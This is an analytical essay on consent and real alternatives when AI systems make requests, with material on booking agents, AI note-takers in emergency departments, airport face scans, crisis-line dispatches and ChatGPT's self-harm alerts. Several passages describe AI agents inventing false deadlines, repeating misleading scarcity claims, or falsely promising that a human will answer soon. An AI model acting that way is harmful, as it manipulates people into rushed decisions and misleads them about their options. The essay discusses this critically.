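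Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Augmenting research consent* that a model seeking consent for research should be no more or less persuasive than a human. They point out that researchers can check transcripts of the model's conversations, but seldom have transcripts of human ones. However, the human standard allows too much persuasion. For example, XY's doctor persuaded XY to accept a recording that XY had already refused.

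### Real and manufactured urgency

An honest agent sometimes has to mention a deadline. If it doesn't tell the traveller that her hold ends at 2:40, she may lose the seats while waiting to speak to her father. Leaving out a real deadline and inventing a false one both steer her choice, the first towards the morning flight and the second towards tonight's.

A deadline is false if the person could say yes shortly after it and still get the same thing on the same terms. A boarding deadline is real, because a passenger who says yes after the gate has closed can't board. If a patient is told to decide about an AI note-taker right away, but could agree ten minutes late and still have it for the rest of the visit, the deadline is false.

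This test isn't enough, because a seller can create a deadline and enforce it, for example by withdrawing a discount after two minutes. A second test is whether the deadline has any purpose besides hurrying the person. An airline limits its free holds so that it can sell the seats to someone else. A two-minute limit on a discount has no such purpose if the seats will still be there afterwards, so the urgency is manufactured even if the seller enforces the limit.

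| Statement | Would a late yes still work? | Does the deadline have another purpose? | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The gate closes at 2:55." | No | Yes, the plane has to leave | Real |
| "The airline will release your hold at 2:40." | No | Yes, others may want the seats | Real |
| "This discount ends in two minutes." | No | No | Manufactured |
| "I need to know now if I can record." | Yes | No | Manufactured |

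The agent may not know whether a claim of scarcity is real. A booking site might show "only 2 seats left" when two seats remain at one price and thirty at a slightly higher one. The agent should check the claim if it can, perhaps by searching for three seats. If it can't, it should name the source, as in "The airline's site shows two seats left," because repeating a misleading claim as fact would make the agent part of the site's dark pattern.

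An AI system should state a real deadline once, as a clock time, and say what will happen then. Telling the person to "hurry" gives neither the time nor the consequence. A clock time lets them decide how to use the minutes they have. A spoken countdown interrupts their thinking every few seconds, and a ticking display distracts them from the facts they need to read. A countdown also adds time pressure, which can strengthen the effect of wording and so make any bias in the rest of the request more harmful.

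### The EU's bans on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

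An AI that invents a deadline is using a deceptive technique, but the EU ban on such techniques requires significant harm, which leaves out many cases. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices count financial and psychological harm as well as physical harm. Tricking someone into spending their rent money might qualify, but selling a wealthy traveller an unnecessary lounge pass probably would not.

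A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might protect the traveller's father if an AI exploited his age-related confusion. It probably would not protect his daughter merely because she was rushed and frightened, since anyone can be in that state, so she would have to rely on the first ban.

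EU consumer law is stricter about false deadlines. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time to get an immediate decision, and it doesn't require proof of significant harm. A booking agent that falsely told her "this fare disappears in five minutes" could therefore put its deployer in breach of consumer law even if Article 5 did not apply.

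### The Amazon settlement

American regulators have mostly dealt with dark patterns through consumer protection law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Amazon, which it had accused of enrolling millions of people in its Prime subscription service without their proper consent and deliberately making it hard to cancel. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

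According to the FTC, shoppers had a harder time finding the option to buy something without joining Prime. In some cases, the button that completed a purchase did not make clear that it also started a subscription. People who wanted to cancel had to get through several web pages of offers and warnings.

Amazon's settlement requires a clear and conspicuous button for declining Prime. The company may no longer use one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which made customers reject a benefit to refuse a subscription. It must also disclose the price and renewal terms during enrolment, and let people cancel easily by the same method they used to sign up.

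Shortly before the settlement, a federal judge ruled that Amazon broke the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing the subscription's terms. Alexa's sample ride request similarly obtains personal data before mentioning the price. The ruling concerned subscriptions and doesn't make that sequence illegal for a single taxi ride, but a fair request would still give the price first.

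The settlement binds only Amazon, but its terms are easy to apply to a spoken request. A booking agent should offer a plain "no" option and state the price before asking for a card. If it can start a subscription by voice, it should also be able to cancel one by voice.

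## Offering an alternative that can be taken in time

A fairly worded request still leaves a person without a real choice if refusing means missing a flight or annoying their doctor. An alternative is real if the person knows about it, can take it before the deadline, loses little by taking it, and isn't punished for it.

Losing time by declining the camera is different from being punished for it. A traveller may wait an extra minute while an officer compares her face with her passport by eye, because that method is slower. Better staffing can shorten the wait. But if the officer then searches her bag because she declined, that is a punishment and should never happen.

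All four conditions have to hold at the same time. For example, a traveller whose flight leaves in fifty minutes gains nothing from hearing that a human can help her in an hour.

### How AI note-takers record a consultation

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes a typical recording. The clinician asks the patient and anyone else present for consent, then starts recording in a phone app. The app records until the clinician stops it, and the software usually drafts a note in less than a minute for the clinician to check.

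*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reviews what health systems have published about seeking consent to these recordings. Clinicians most often ask aloud at the visit, and written forms are the next most common method. Software vendors largely leave the process to hospitals.

If a patient refuses an AI scribe, the doctor can write the note, as most emergency doctors still do. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* describes a study of more than 198,000 emergency visits. Doctors had no scribe in 87.7% of them, a human scribe in 8% and an AI scribe in 4.3%.

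The patient loses little by refusing, but the doctor loses some time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford study of 10,344 emergency visits, linked using an AI scribe to about 73 seconds less note-writing per patient during the shift. Doctors chose when to use it, so some of the difference may be because they used it with easier patients, although the researchers adjusted for several differences. In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* (2026), none of the 14 doctors surveyed preferred to write notes unaided.

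The person asking for consent therefore often wants a yes, and the patient may be able to tell. One physician asked Lawrence and colleagues, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A patient in the same study suggested that the front desk should ask instead.

### The form signed on arrival

Some hospitals would like to obtain this consent through a line in the general consent form, which patients sign on arrival to authorise treatment and billing. In the newsletter article *The General Consent Trap*, Ashoo argues that this is especially unsafe in an emergency department.

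A patient in pain may sign several pages without noticing a line about AI, so the signature is weak evidence that they knew they could refuse. The same signature covers treatment and payment, which they probably want to agree to, so someone who objects only to the recording has to strike out a clause or reject the whole packet. The form also doesn't cover a relative who arrives later, or show that the patient could still follow a conversation by the time the doctor came.

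In states such as California, Florida, Illinois and Pennsylvania, everyone in a confidential conversation must consent before anyone records it. Ashoo doubts that a buried clause is enough to get that consent. He also warns doctors to ask permission and get an answer before they press "record", because otherwise the app records the patient before the patient has agreed.

Ashoo recommends asking patients about the AI separately, and Lawrence and colleagues also advise keeping that choice apart from general consent forms. If the patient refuses at check-in, Ashoo proposes that the records system disable the record button. That would have spared XY the questions that followed the refusal.

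For patients who can't decide, Ashoo would keep the app off unless a legally authorised representative consents. He concedes that these are often the cases in which doctors most want precise notes. A doctor could dictate a summary after leaving the bedside. This keeps the patient's voice out of the recording, though the software company may still receive the medical details.

### What EMTALA does and doesn't do

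The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA), a US law from 1986, covers hospitals that participate in Medicare and have an emergency department. They must examine anyone who comes in asking for care, and stabilise an emergency condition or arrange a proper transfer, even if the person can't pay. Ashoo points out that this duty doesn't depend on signed paperwork, so a patient who strikes out the AI clause must still receive this care.

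EMTALA thus forbids the worst punishment for refusing, but it doesn't regulate recording. It doesn't require a hospital to mention the AI, doesn't turn a signature into consent to be recorded, and wouldn't stop a doctor from being curt. A patient who has never heard of the law may still fear being denied treatment for not signing the form, so staff need to reassure them.

### Why refusal rates vary so much

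Reported refusal rates are often very low. Lawrence and colleagues cite a review in which Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, found that fewer than 0.5% of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small pilot in palliative care, doctors asked 21 patients for consent and all of them agreed.

Lawrence and colleagues got a different result when they surveyed 103 patients in New York. Given a brief description of the tool, 81.6% said yes, but only 55.3% did when given more detail about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. The survey was paid and online, and most of the patients had degrees, so the figures don't predict refusals in a clinic. But they suggest that some patients agree because they don't know what happens to the recording.

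Kaiser's procedures also allowed staff to inform patients by putting up a sign. Patients who never saw the sign would not have refused, even though they hadn't agreed to anything. A low refusal rate is good evidence of consent only if patients knew they could say no and found it easy.

Patients at UC Davis Health preferred to hear about the AI scribe early, ideally when booking or checking in, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout*. Emergency patients don't book, so the earliest chance to tell them is usually at check-in or triage. Patients too ill to discuss it then should get the alternative by default.

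### Lawsuits over recording

Several patients have sued over recordings they say they never agreed to. One sued in November 2025 after learning from his medical notes that a Sharp HealthCare clinic had recorded his appointment, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that this case and another in California also allege that the AI's notes included false statements that patients had consented.

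If that allegation is true, the notes are worse than no evidence, because they would lead anyone who checked to believe that the patient had been asked for consent. A hospital should record who asked, when, and what the patient answered, rather than let the software insert a standard sentence.

In April 2026, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court. In their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), they object both to recording conversations and to sending them to outside systems. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a suit that makes a similar claim under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

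A newer lawsuit, against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, involves emergency care. Van Alstin reports in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that a parent whose family had used the emergency room says nobody told them the AI was on. The suit also alleges that the software company, Abridge, used recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. If the parent didn't know about the recorder, they couldn't have asked the doctor to switch it off, even if the doctor would have agreed.

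### Face scans at airport checkpoints

The traveller may face another request before she reaches her gate. At many US airports, Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers ask passengers to stand in front of a camera, and software compares the new photograph with the one on their identity document. Passengers may decline and have an officer check their identity without the software. As of June 2025, TSA promised in its published policy that this check would take no longer and that passengers who chose it would keep their place in line.

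In *Comply to Fly?*, Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) compared that promise with 420 travellers' reports from 91 airports, covering March 2024 to June 2025. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group critical of face scanning, collected the reports through a public survey. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, so the survey may exaggerate mistreatment. But the group also taught people that they could opt out, so ordinary passengers may know even less about the alternative than these respondents did.

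| Condition | What travellers reported |
|---|---|
| Knowing about the alternative | 55.5% saw no sign about opting out, and about 99% said no officer told them they could |
| Taking it in time | 82 people said the scan happened before they could opt out |
| Losing little | 27 people described extra manual screening after opting out |
| Avoiding punishment | Of 192 who described their treatment, 130 reported negative treatment and 64 respectful treatment (two reported both) |

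Signs help only if people can see them. The privacy group EPIC (2024) published a photograph of barriers blocking the opt-out information at Boston Logan. In the survey, 35 of 49 travellers at that airport had not seen an opt-out sign.

Of the 237 people who asked to opt out, 82.3% succeeded, 12.2% did not, and the rest weren't sure. Few of the 174 who didn't ask had freely chosen to be scanned. Eighty-three didn't know they could refuse, 48 said the scan came too soon, 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences, and the other eight gave none of these reasons.

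Whether the alternative is usable can depend on the officer's attitude. Two travellers described opting out of the photo at the Las Vegas airport in March 2025. One officer said "That's fine" and checked the licence by hand. Another closed her lane, left the passenger waiting for five minutes, spent five more on the documents, and suggested accepting the photo next time. In San Francisco, a traveller waited about ten minutes while staff fetched equipment for the manual check. Equal treatment requires working equipment at every lane and officers who know how to use it.

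The passenger also can't know which officer she will get. Thirty people in the survey mentioned time pressure, and some said they would have opted out if they hadn't feared missing their flight. An officer could remove much of that fear by saying, "Photo or manual check? Both take about the same time," if that is true.

### When a face scan is not optional

In the United States, TSA policy lets travelers opt out of facial recognition at security checkpoints. Fight for the Future's *Stop the Spread of Facial Recognition at Airports* supports a bill that would make this a legal right. Border control is stricter under a rule in force since December 2025, which allows US officers to photograph all non-citizens entering or leaving the country. Citizens can ask for a manual check instead.

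The EU also treats convenience and border control differently. Under the GDPR, an airline or airport that uses face recognition to speed up boarding normally needs passengers' explicit consent, so it has to offer another way to board. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that passengers should control their stored face data, either by keeping it on their own device or through an encryption key that only they hold.

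At the external border, however, the EU's Entry/Exit System has been registering the faces and fingerprints of most short-stay visitors from outside the EU since October 2025. Border guards refuse entry to visitors who won't provide them. The AI Act doesn't change this. Its ban on live facial recognition in public places applies to law enforcement, has exceptions, and doesn't cover checking a passenger against her own passport.

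If people who refuse a scan will be turned away, staff should tell them that the scan is required. Likewise, an emergency line that records calls whether or not callers agree should present the recording as a requirement.

### Reaching a person at the airline

When an airline cancels a flight, its booking assistant can rebook most passengers in less time than they would spend queuing at a desk. But some passengers need help from a person, perhaps because the assistant can't tell that two travellers must sit together, or because it is wrong about what the airline owes them.

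The US *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* requires airlines to give customers free access to a live agent at all hours, by phone, chat or text. It doesn't set a maximum wait in minutes, so an airline might comply and still leave a traveller waiting until her flight has gone.

A way to reach a human agent also has to be easy to find. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man relied on the airline chatbot's mistaken advice about claiming a bereavement fare after his grandmother died. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the site against another. Expecting a passenger running between gates to search a website for a human agent's phone number is at least as unreasonable.

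Some callers may object to the assistant because it records them. In August 2025 a federal court in California refused to dismiss a suit against ConverseNow, whose AI answers restaurants' phones, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). The plaintiff says the company unlawfully intercepted and recorded her call to Domino's. The court hasn't ruled that she is right, but an airline that records calls would be wise to offer callers another way to get help before the recording starts.

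The traveller's own AI agent can join the airline's phone queue as soon as the cancellation notice arrives, since waiting commits her to nothing. It can then tell her, "Someone at the airline should be free in twenty minutes. Your seats are on hold for thirty." If the wait is forty minutes, it should tell her that too, because the hold would expire before anyone answered. Once she has decided, it should leave the queue so that it doesn't delay passengers who still need help.

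When a staff member answers, the agent should pass on the booking and the options already found, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. The staff member also needs the authority to change the booking, because someone who can only repeat the assistant's answer offers little alternative.

### Choosing the kind of alternative

A human is the most familiar alternative to an AI, but people can also take a slower route, give narrower permission, or decide later.

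| Alternative | For the patient | For the traveller | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human | A human scribe takes the notes | An airline agent rebooks her | The wait outlasts the deadline |
| A slower route | The doctor types the note | An officer checks her passport by eye | The delay costs her the flight |
| A narrower permission | The doctor pauses the recording for private matters | Her agent holds the seats but can't buy them | The system can't keep to the limit |
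| A later decision | The doctor asks again once the pain has eased | She decides before a free hold expires | The option disappears first |

A narrower permission often suits people who object to only part of a request. In the survey by Lawrence and colleagues, 59.2% of patients didn't want the software company to have their data, although 74.8% were comfortable with their doctor using the tool. Some of those patients might accept a recorder that kept everything within the hospital. If the hospital's software can't work that way, staff mustn't offer that option.

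Patients can also narrow their permission during the visit. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reports that some ask for the recorder to be switched off partway through, and recommends visible pause controls. But asking for a pause can be revealing, since XY would have had to ask just before mentioning drugs. The doctor could instead pause the recorder for every patient before asking about drugs or similar subjects. About half of the patients surveyed by Lawrence and colleagues said they would censor themselves about illegal activity if the tool was on.

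Deciding later is best when waiting does little harm, as with a free hold. For a patient, deciding later means leaving the recorder off for now. Recording first and letting the patient object afterwards doesn't offer the same choice, because by then the company may already have the audio, and the patient may not be able to hear it. The AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge has ruled that patients have no right to such recordings.

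An AI should usually offer whichever alternative keeps most of what the person wants and is certain to be available. For the traveller, that is the hold followed by the morning seats. She may still want to speak to a human, but her fallback shouldn't depend on one answering in time.

### The cost of keeping humans available

The main objection to requiring a human fallback is that staff are scarcest when people most need them. A storm can strand hundreds of travellers at once, and an airline that hired enough staff to help them all would pay most of those staff to sit idle on other days. Emergency lines have the same problem, since a New Orleans caller who declines the AI has to wait for a busy operator.

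Suppose a cancellation strands 150 passengers, each needs six minutes with an airline agent, and the last useful flight closes in 50 minutes. Five agents could help 40 passengers in time, and helping everyone would take 19 agents.

If an AI assistant can rebook 120 of those passengers, the same five agents could help the other 30 within 36 minutes, which makes human help a more realistic alternative. But if the airline then cuts its staff from five agents to one, the last of the 30 will wait about three hours, as long as the last of the 150 would have waited without the AI. The cost objection is therefore weak when the deployer's own cuts caused the shortage.

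The airline can also serve people in order of deadline. A passenger whose flight closes in fifty minutes should speak to a human agent before a passenger leaving tomorrow, even if the passenger leaving tomorrow called first. Nobody has to justify wanting a human, because the airline already knows the departure times.

Refusals are easier to accommodate with AI note-takers. If all 20 patients in an eight-hour emergency shift refused, the doctor would lose the tool's estimated saving of 24 minutes. If 45% refused, as in the New York survey after fuller disclosure, the doctor would lose about 11 minutes. Asking also takes time, and one emergency doctor complained about having to explain the tool. But a fourteen-second request uses about a fifth of the 73 seconds the tool saves when a patient agrees.

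The time saved matters in a crowded department, where 11 minutes might be enough to see another patient. A hospital can reasonably allow for the extra time when it plans its staffing. It shouldn't put the burden on the patient who refuses, or leave the doctor to recover the time by pressing patients to agree.

Sometimes no human can come in time, even with good planning. The AI should then say so and offer what it can, such as a hold or a written record of the passenger's request for the airline to deal with later. Falsely telling her that an agent will be with her shortly is harmful, because she may let the hold expire while she waits.

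## Acting before asking, and what is owed afterwards

A traveller who can't reach a human will still have her seats in the morning, so her agent can wait for an answer. When someone may die within minutes, waiting is dangerous too, and an AI or its deployer may have to act without the person's agreement or even after a refusal. Suicide crisis lines have long faced this decision, and they sometimes send an ambulance or the police to callers who have said no.

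### How a crisis line decides to send help

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a US network of more than 200 local centres that people can call or text. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone about suicide, and a supplementary guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes. Counsellors ask whether the person has thought of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day.

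A caller is at "imminent risk" if the counsellor believes they will probably kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless someone acts. Even then, the counsellor must first try to agree a plan with the caller, using the least invasive measure that would keep them safe, such as a friend staying the night or a visit from a mobile team of mental health workers. If the caller remains unwilling or unable to keep themselves safe, or has already begun an attempt, the counsellor must send emergency services as a last resort, whether or not the caller agrees.

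A supervisor must be available at all hours and should ideally approve the request first. The centre must then confirm that responders reached the person. It must also review the decision, ideally within 72 hours. The review form records whether staff tried to get consent and whether they asked about a psychiatric advance directive, a document people write while well to set out how they want to be treated in a crisis. The guide describes this review as part of the accountability needed "when an individual's right to choose is taken away". But the form has no space for the caller's view of what happened.

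This rule goes further than the emergency treatment exception, which covers only patients who can't decide and have not refused, because it doesn't require a counsellor to find that a caller lacks capacity. One defence is that nobody can assess capacity properly in a few minutes by phone, and a wrong guess could be fatal. 988 Lifeline (2024) offers another, citing research that people are typically ambivalent about dying and seem to be ambivalent when they choose to call a suicide prevention service.

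The argument from ambivalence justifies keeping someone alive tonight better than it justifies a long stay in hospital. It also doesn't justify an AI overriding refusals in general, because a capable patient who turns down surgery has given no comparable sign of wanting to be stopped.

### How often it happens

Christopher Drapeau, who works for the organisation that runs the Lifeline, compiled the centres' own figures in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (2024). He reports that one group of centres answered 1,968,317 calls over four years and sent emergency services in response to 38,759 of them (2.0%). Callers had agreed in 16,779 of these cases and had not agreed in 16,402, or about one in every 120 calls answered. In the other 5,578, responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether they had agreed.

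988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* tells the public that over half of dispatches happen with the caller's consent. In Drapeau's figures, this is true only if we exclude the people responders couldn't find. If we include them, the share with recorded consent is 43%.

The figures are also patchy, because the number of centres in this group that reported data fell from 92 to 20, and centres may count cases differently. Centres also differ in how often they dispatch someone, from 0.5% to 8.5% of calls in a 2007 sample of four, so a caller's chance of an unwanted visit may depend on which centre answers.

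Counsellors can also do too little. Drapeau describes a study that monitored calls in 2003 and 2004 and found 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in only six cases. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor did nothing to start a rescue. The Lifeline wrote its guidelines on imminent risk because of findings like these.

### What people say afterwards

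Two interview studies cover crisis care in general, not only crisis lines. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, several people had entered care involuntarily, after someone else judged them to be at risk. One person described police officers who beat and handcuffed them without asking any questions, and two other officers who "treated me like a person". Most accounts of ambulance crews were positive.

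*Service users' perspectives on acute, outreach and outpatient psychiatric crisis interventions* reports interviews with 25 people in Bremen, Germany. Police had been involved in eight of the cases. People felt supported by calm communication, clear explanations and a part in the decision, and distressed by too little information. Both studies are small, and neither can show how most people feel about an unwanted rescue. They do suggest that how responders behave matters a great deal, and a counsellor who sends help has little control over that.

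### What ChatGPT does

OpenAI treats danger to other people differently from danger to the user. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. If users may harm themselves, ChatGPT gives them details of local crisis services and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private.

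Parents who have linked their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can get alerts about serious self-harm concerns. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says these alerts are on by default. Trained reviewers check the concern before an alert goes out, and the parent receives a short description without any of the conversation. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent will be told. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and considers this better than staying silent. It has said it is working out when to contact law enforcement.

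OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose someone to be alerted if the software detects a serious concern about self-harm. The contact has to accept within a week. When the software detects such a concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. Reviewers then decide whether to send an alert, aiming to take less than an hour, and any alert leaves out the details of the chat. An hour is too long if a suicide attempt has already begun, so the user still depends on a crisis line then.

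Trusted Contact is a form of advance permission. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside says that members of her peer support groups, who are among the people the feature is meant for, had asked for a contact they could set up in advance, while thinking clearly.

But NPR found that ChatGPT didn't mention the feature to a new user. When she asked about it aloud, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing and seems suicidal. By then the feature is harder to set up, and the contact may not accept for days. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which makes it harder for them to name anyone. OpenAI could reach more people by asking at sign-up, as a doctor's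 office asks for an emergency contact.

The alerts are not fully reliable either. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported failures in October. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a test in which two of four linked parents got no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but parents who expect an alert may wrongly assume their child is safe when none arrives. Referral to a crisis line can also fail. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports new research finding that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often didn't direct people to help.

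### Does intervening save more people than it deters?

Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her parents, her therapist or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She later died by suicide. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that the chatbot didn't report the danger, as a human therapist would have had to. Her case shows why a chatbot may be the only one able to raise the alarm. It can also support an argument against reporting, since some people may confide in a chatbot because it won't report them.

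Many people fear being reported. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), which draws on accounts from people who have sought help, calls for an end to all interventions without consent. Mad in America, an advocacy site, argues that fear of being reported makes undocumented trans people less likely to seek help in a crisis. However, people who expressed these concerns in the poll may still call.

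People who are deterred from calling a crisis line probably miss out on some benefit. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of crisis lines, all of which found that callers were less distressed afterwards. Several compared the same callers before and after the call, so some callers might have felt better without calling.

Whether the policy saves lives overall depends on how many deaths the dispatches prevent and how many people die because fear of a dispatch kept them from calling. Both are hard to measure. Suppose 100,000 people call. At the rate in Drapeau's figures, about 830 of them would be sent help without their consent. The other numbers in this example are invented, because Drapeau's figures cover only dispatches. If one in 50 dispatches prevents a death, the policy saves about 17 lives. But if fear of the policy stops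 another 5,000 people from calling, and a call would have saved one in 300 of them, about 17 people die as a result, and the policy saves no lives overall.

A chatbot company that called emergency services would face the same problem on a larger scale. NPR estimates that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. Calling emergency services for 1% of them would mean 10,000 dispatches a week. The centres in Drapeau's main count took more than two years to make that many dispatches without consent. The software also would not have an exact location for most of those users.

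Given this uncertainty, a chatbot should normally turn first to someone the user has chosen. Calling emergency services without consent is easier to justify when an attempt seems to be under way, the user can't or won't get help, and a trained person has checked the conversation. The company should explain its rule for contacting others before people confide in the chatbot. This will deter some people from confiding, but a secret rule would deny everyone the choice of whom to tell, and would probably deter more people once it became known.

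### "Vital interests" under the GDPR

In the EU, an organisation that sends help also needs a legal basis for using the person's data. Article 6(1)(d) of the GDPR allows this use when it is necessary to protect the vital interests of the person or someone else, which the recitals describe as interests essential for life. An emergency line can therefore locate the phone of a caller who has stopped answering, but it can't read his old messages unless that is necessary to save him.

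Health data needs a further justification. The vital-interests justification in Article 9(2)(c) applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent, so it would cover an unconscious caller but not a lucid one who refuses an ambulance. A message about suicidal thoughts will usually count as health data, so a company that wanted to alert a lucid user's sister against his wishes would need another justification, such as a specific national law. Trusted Contact largely avoids this problem if the user has explicitly consented beforehand.

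The vital interests basis also stops applying once the danger has passed. Training a model on the recording of a rescue may help future callers, but it isn't necessary to save the person in danger, so the deployer needs a separate basis for it. The GDPR's general right to object doesn't cover data used on the vital interests basis. People can ask for erasure once the data is no longer needed, but they are unlikely to if nobody has told them it exists.

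### What the deployer owes once the danger has passed

After acting without consent, a deployer owes the person a plain account of what it did and a way to undo whatever can be undone. It should ask before continuing, and delete any data it collected solely for the emergency.

Suppose a driver in a European city calls the emergency line after a crash. Every operator is busy, so an AI answers and tells him it is an AI. He gives his name and then stops responding.

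| Time | What happens | What the line owes him |
|---|---|---|
| 21:06 | The AI locates his phone, and an operator sends an ambulance | A record of who decided, and why |
| 21:09 | The operator texts the emergency contact on his phone, his sister, and begins sending her updates | Telling her only what she needs to know |
| 21:16 | The ambulance reaches him | An end to the tracking and the recording |
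| 21:30 | The operator closes the case | Deletion of his phone's location history, apart from the crash site |
| 10:15 next day | A nurse confirms that he can follow a conversation | An account, and a question about the updates |
| Within 72 hours | A supervisor reviews the decision | A chance to give his side |
| Day 30 | The time for keeping the recording ends | Deletion, unless he has agreed otherwise or complained |

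At 10:15 the nurse could read him this message from the line:

"Last night you stopped answering, so an AI located your phone and an operator sent an ambulance. We also texted your sister. Should we keep updating her? If you don't answer, we'll stop."

The explanation takes about thirteen seconds. The line should also send it in writing, with the times and a number to call, since he may not remember the conversation. The people interviewed in Bremen would probably have valued such an explanation. OpenAI's Trusted Contact could offer something similar. OpenAI says it warns users that it may alert their contact, but doesn't mention telling them afterwards whether it did.

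If he had only dropped his phone, the line should correct what it can by telling his sister so, cancelling any charge and removing any note that might affect how operators treat his next call. It can't undo the ambulance journey or make his sister forget the crash.

The question about his sister comes first because the updates are still going out. As with deferred consent in medical trials, his answer can authorise only what happens next. The request to train a model on the recording should come separately, in writing and without a deadline, perhaps after he has gone home. If he never replies, the line should not use the recording.

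Some records have to remain. The ambulance service may have a legal duty to keep its log, and a complaint would be hard to investigate without the recording. The line should tell him which records it is keeping, why, and for how long, because it would be false to say "we've deleted your data."

If he had refused the ambulance and the operator had sent it anyway, the line would also owe him an explanation of why it overrode him and the offer of a review by someone who wasn't involved.

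### Adaptive Consent

A deletion date is useless if the recording has already been copied into a training set. To try to prevent this, Javed, Mussiraliyeva and colleagues propose in *Adaptive Consent in Crisis AI* (2026) that each record carry the person's permission in a tag that software can read. The tag states what the record may be used for, in which phase of a crisis (emergency, recovery or preparedness), and until when. It also states whether the record may be used to train a model, or only for retrieval, in which a model looks up records while answering a question.

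Software checks the tag whenever someone tries to reuse the record. A training job can load only records whose tags allow training for the job's purpose at that time, and a search returns only records that match the current purpose and phase. Another organisation can receive a record only if it can keep to the same limits. The system logs each use so an auditor can later compare it with the permission in force at the time.

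The line could tag the driver's recording with the purpose "sending help", the phase "emergency", an expiry date of day 30 and "no" for training. Someone building a training set on day 12 would then not include it by accident. If the driver agreed to training on day 15, the line would change only the training tag.

The abstract claims that Adaptive Consent can reduce the risk of data misuse by up to 40%, but the paper reports no experiment. It doesn't define misuse risk, give a baseline or mention the figure again. The claim is therefore no evidence that the system works, though checking permission at each use is a sensible idea.

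The design also has gaps. The sample code filters records by purpose and phase but not by expiry date, so a record whose permission had lapsed would still appear unless another part of the system had removed it. The phases suit a flood or an epidemic better than one man's crash, because his emergency ends when he is safe, even if the city's emergency lasts for weeks. An organisation that wants the data also has a reason to prolong the emergency phase. Javed and colleagues acknowledge that partners may not carry the tags over, and that teams may skip the tagging in an emergency and never do it later.

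Enforcing a tag also doesn't make the consent behind it valid. If the AI had asked the driver about training during the call and he had mumbled "yes", the software would enforce that answer as strictly as a considered one. The tag should therefore default to "no" for everything the rescue doesn't need.

### Withdrawal after training

Withdrawing consent is easy while a recording is just a file, because the deployer can block and delete it. But deleting the file doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. Javed and colleagues concede that a record's influence may spread through several versions of a model, and that removing it may mean retraining the model and rebuilding its search indexes.

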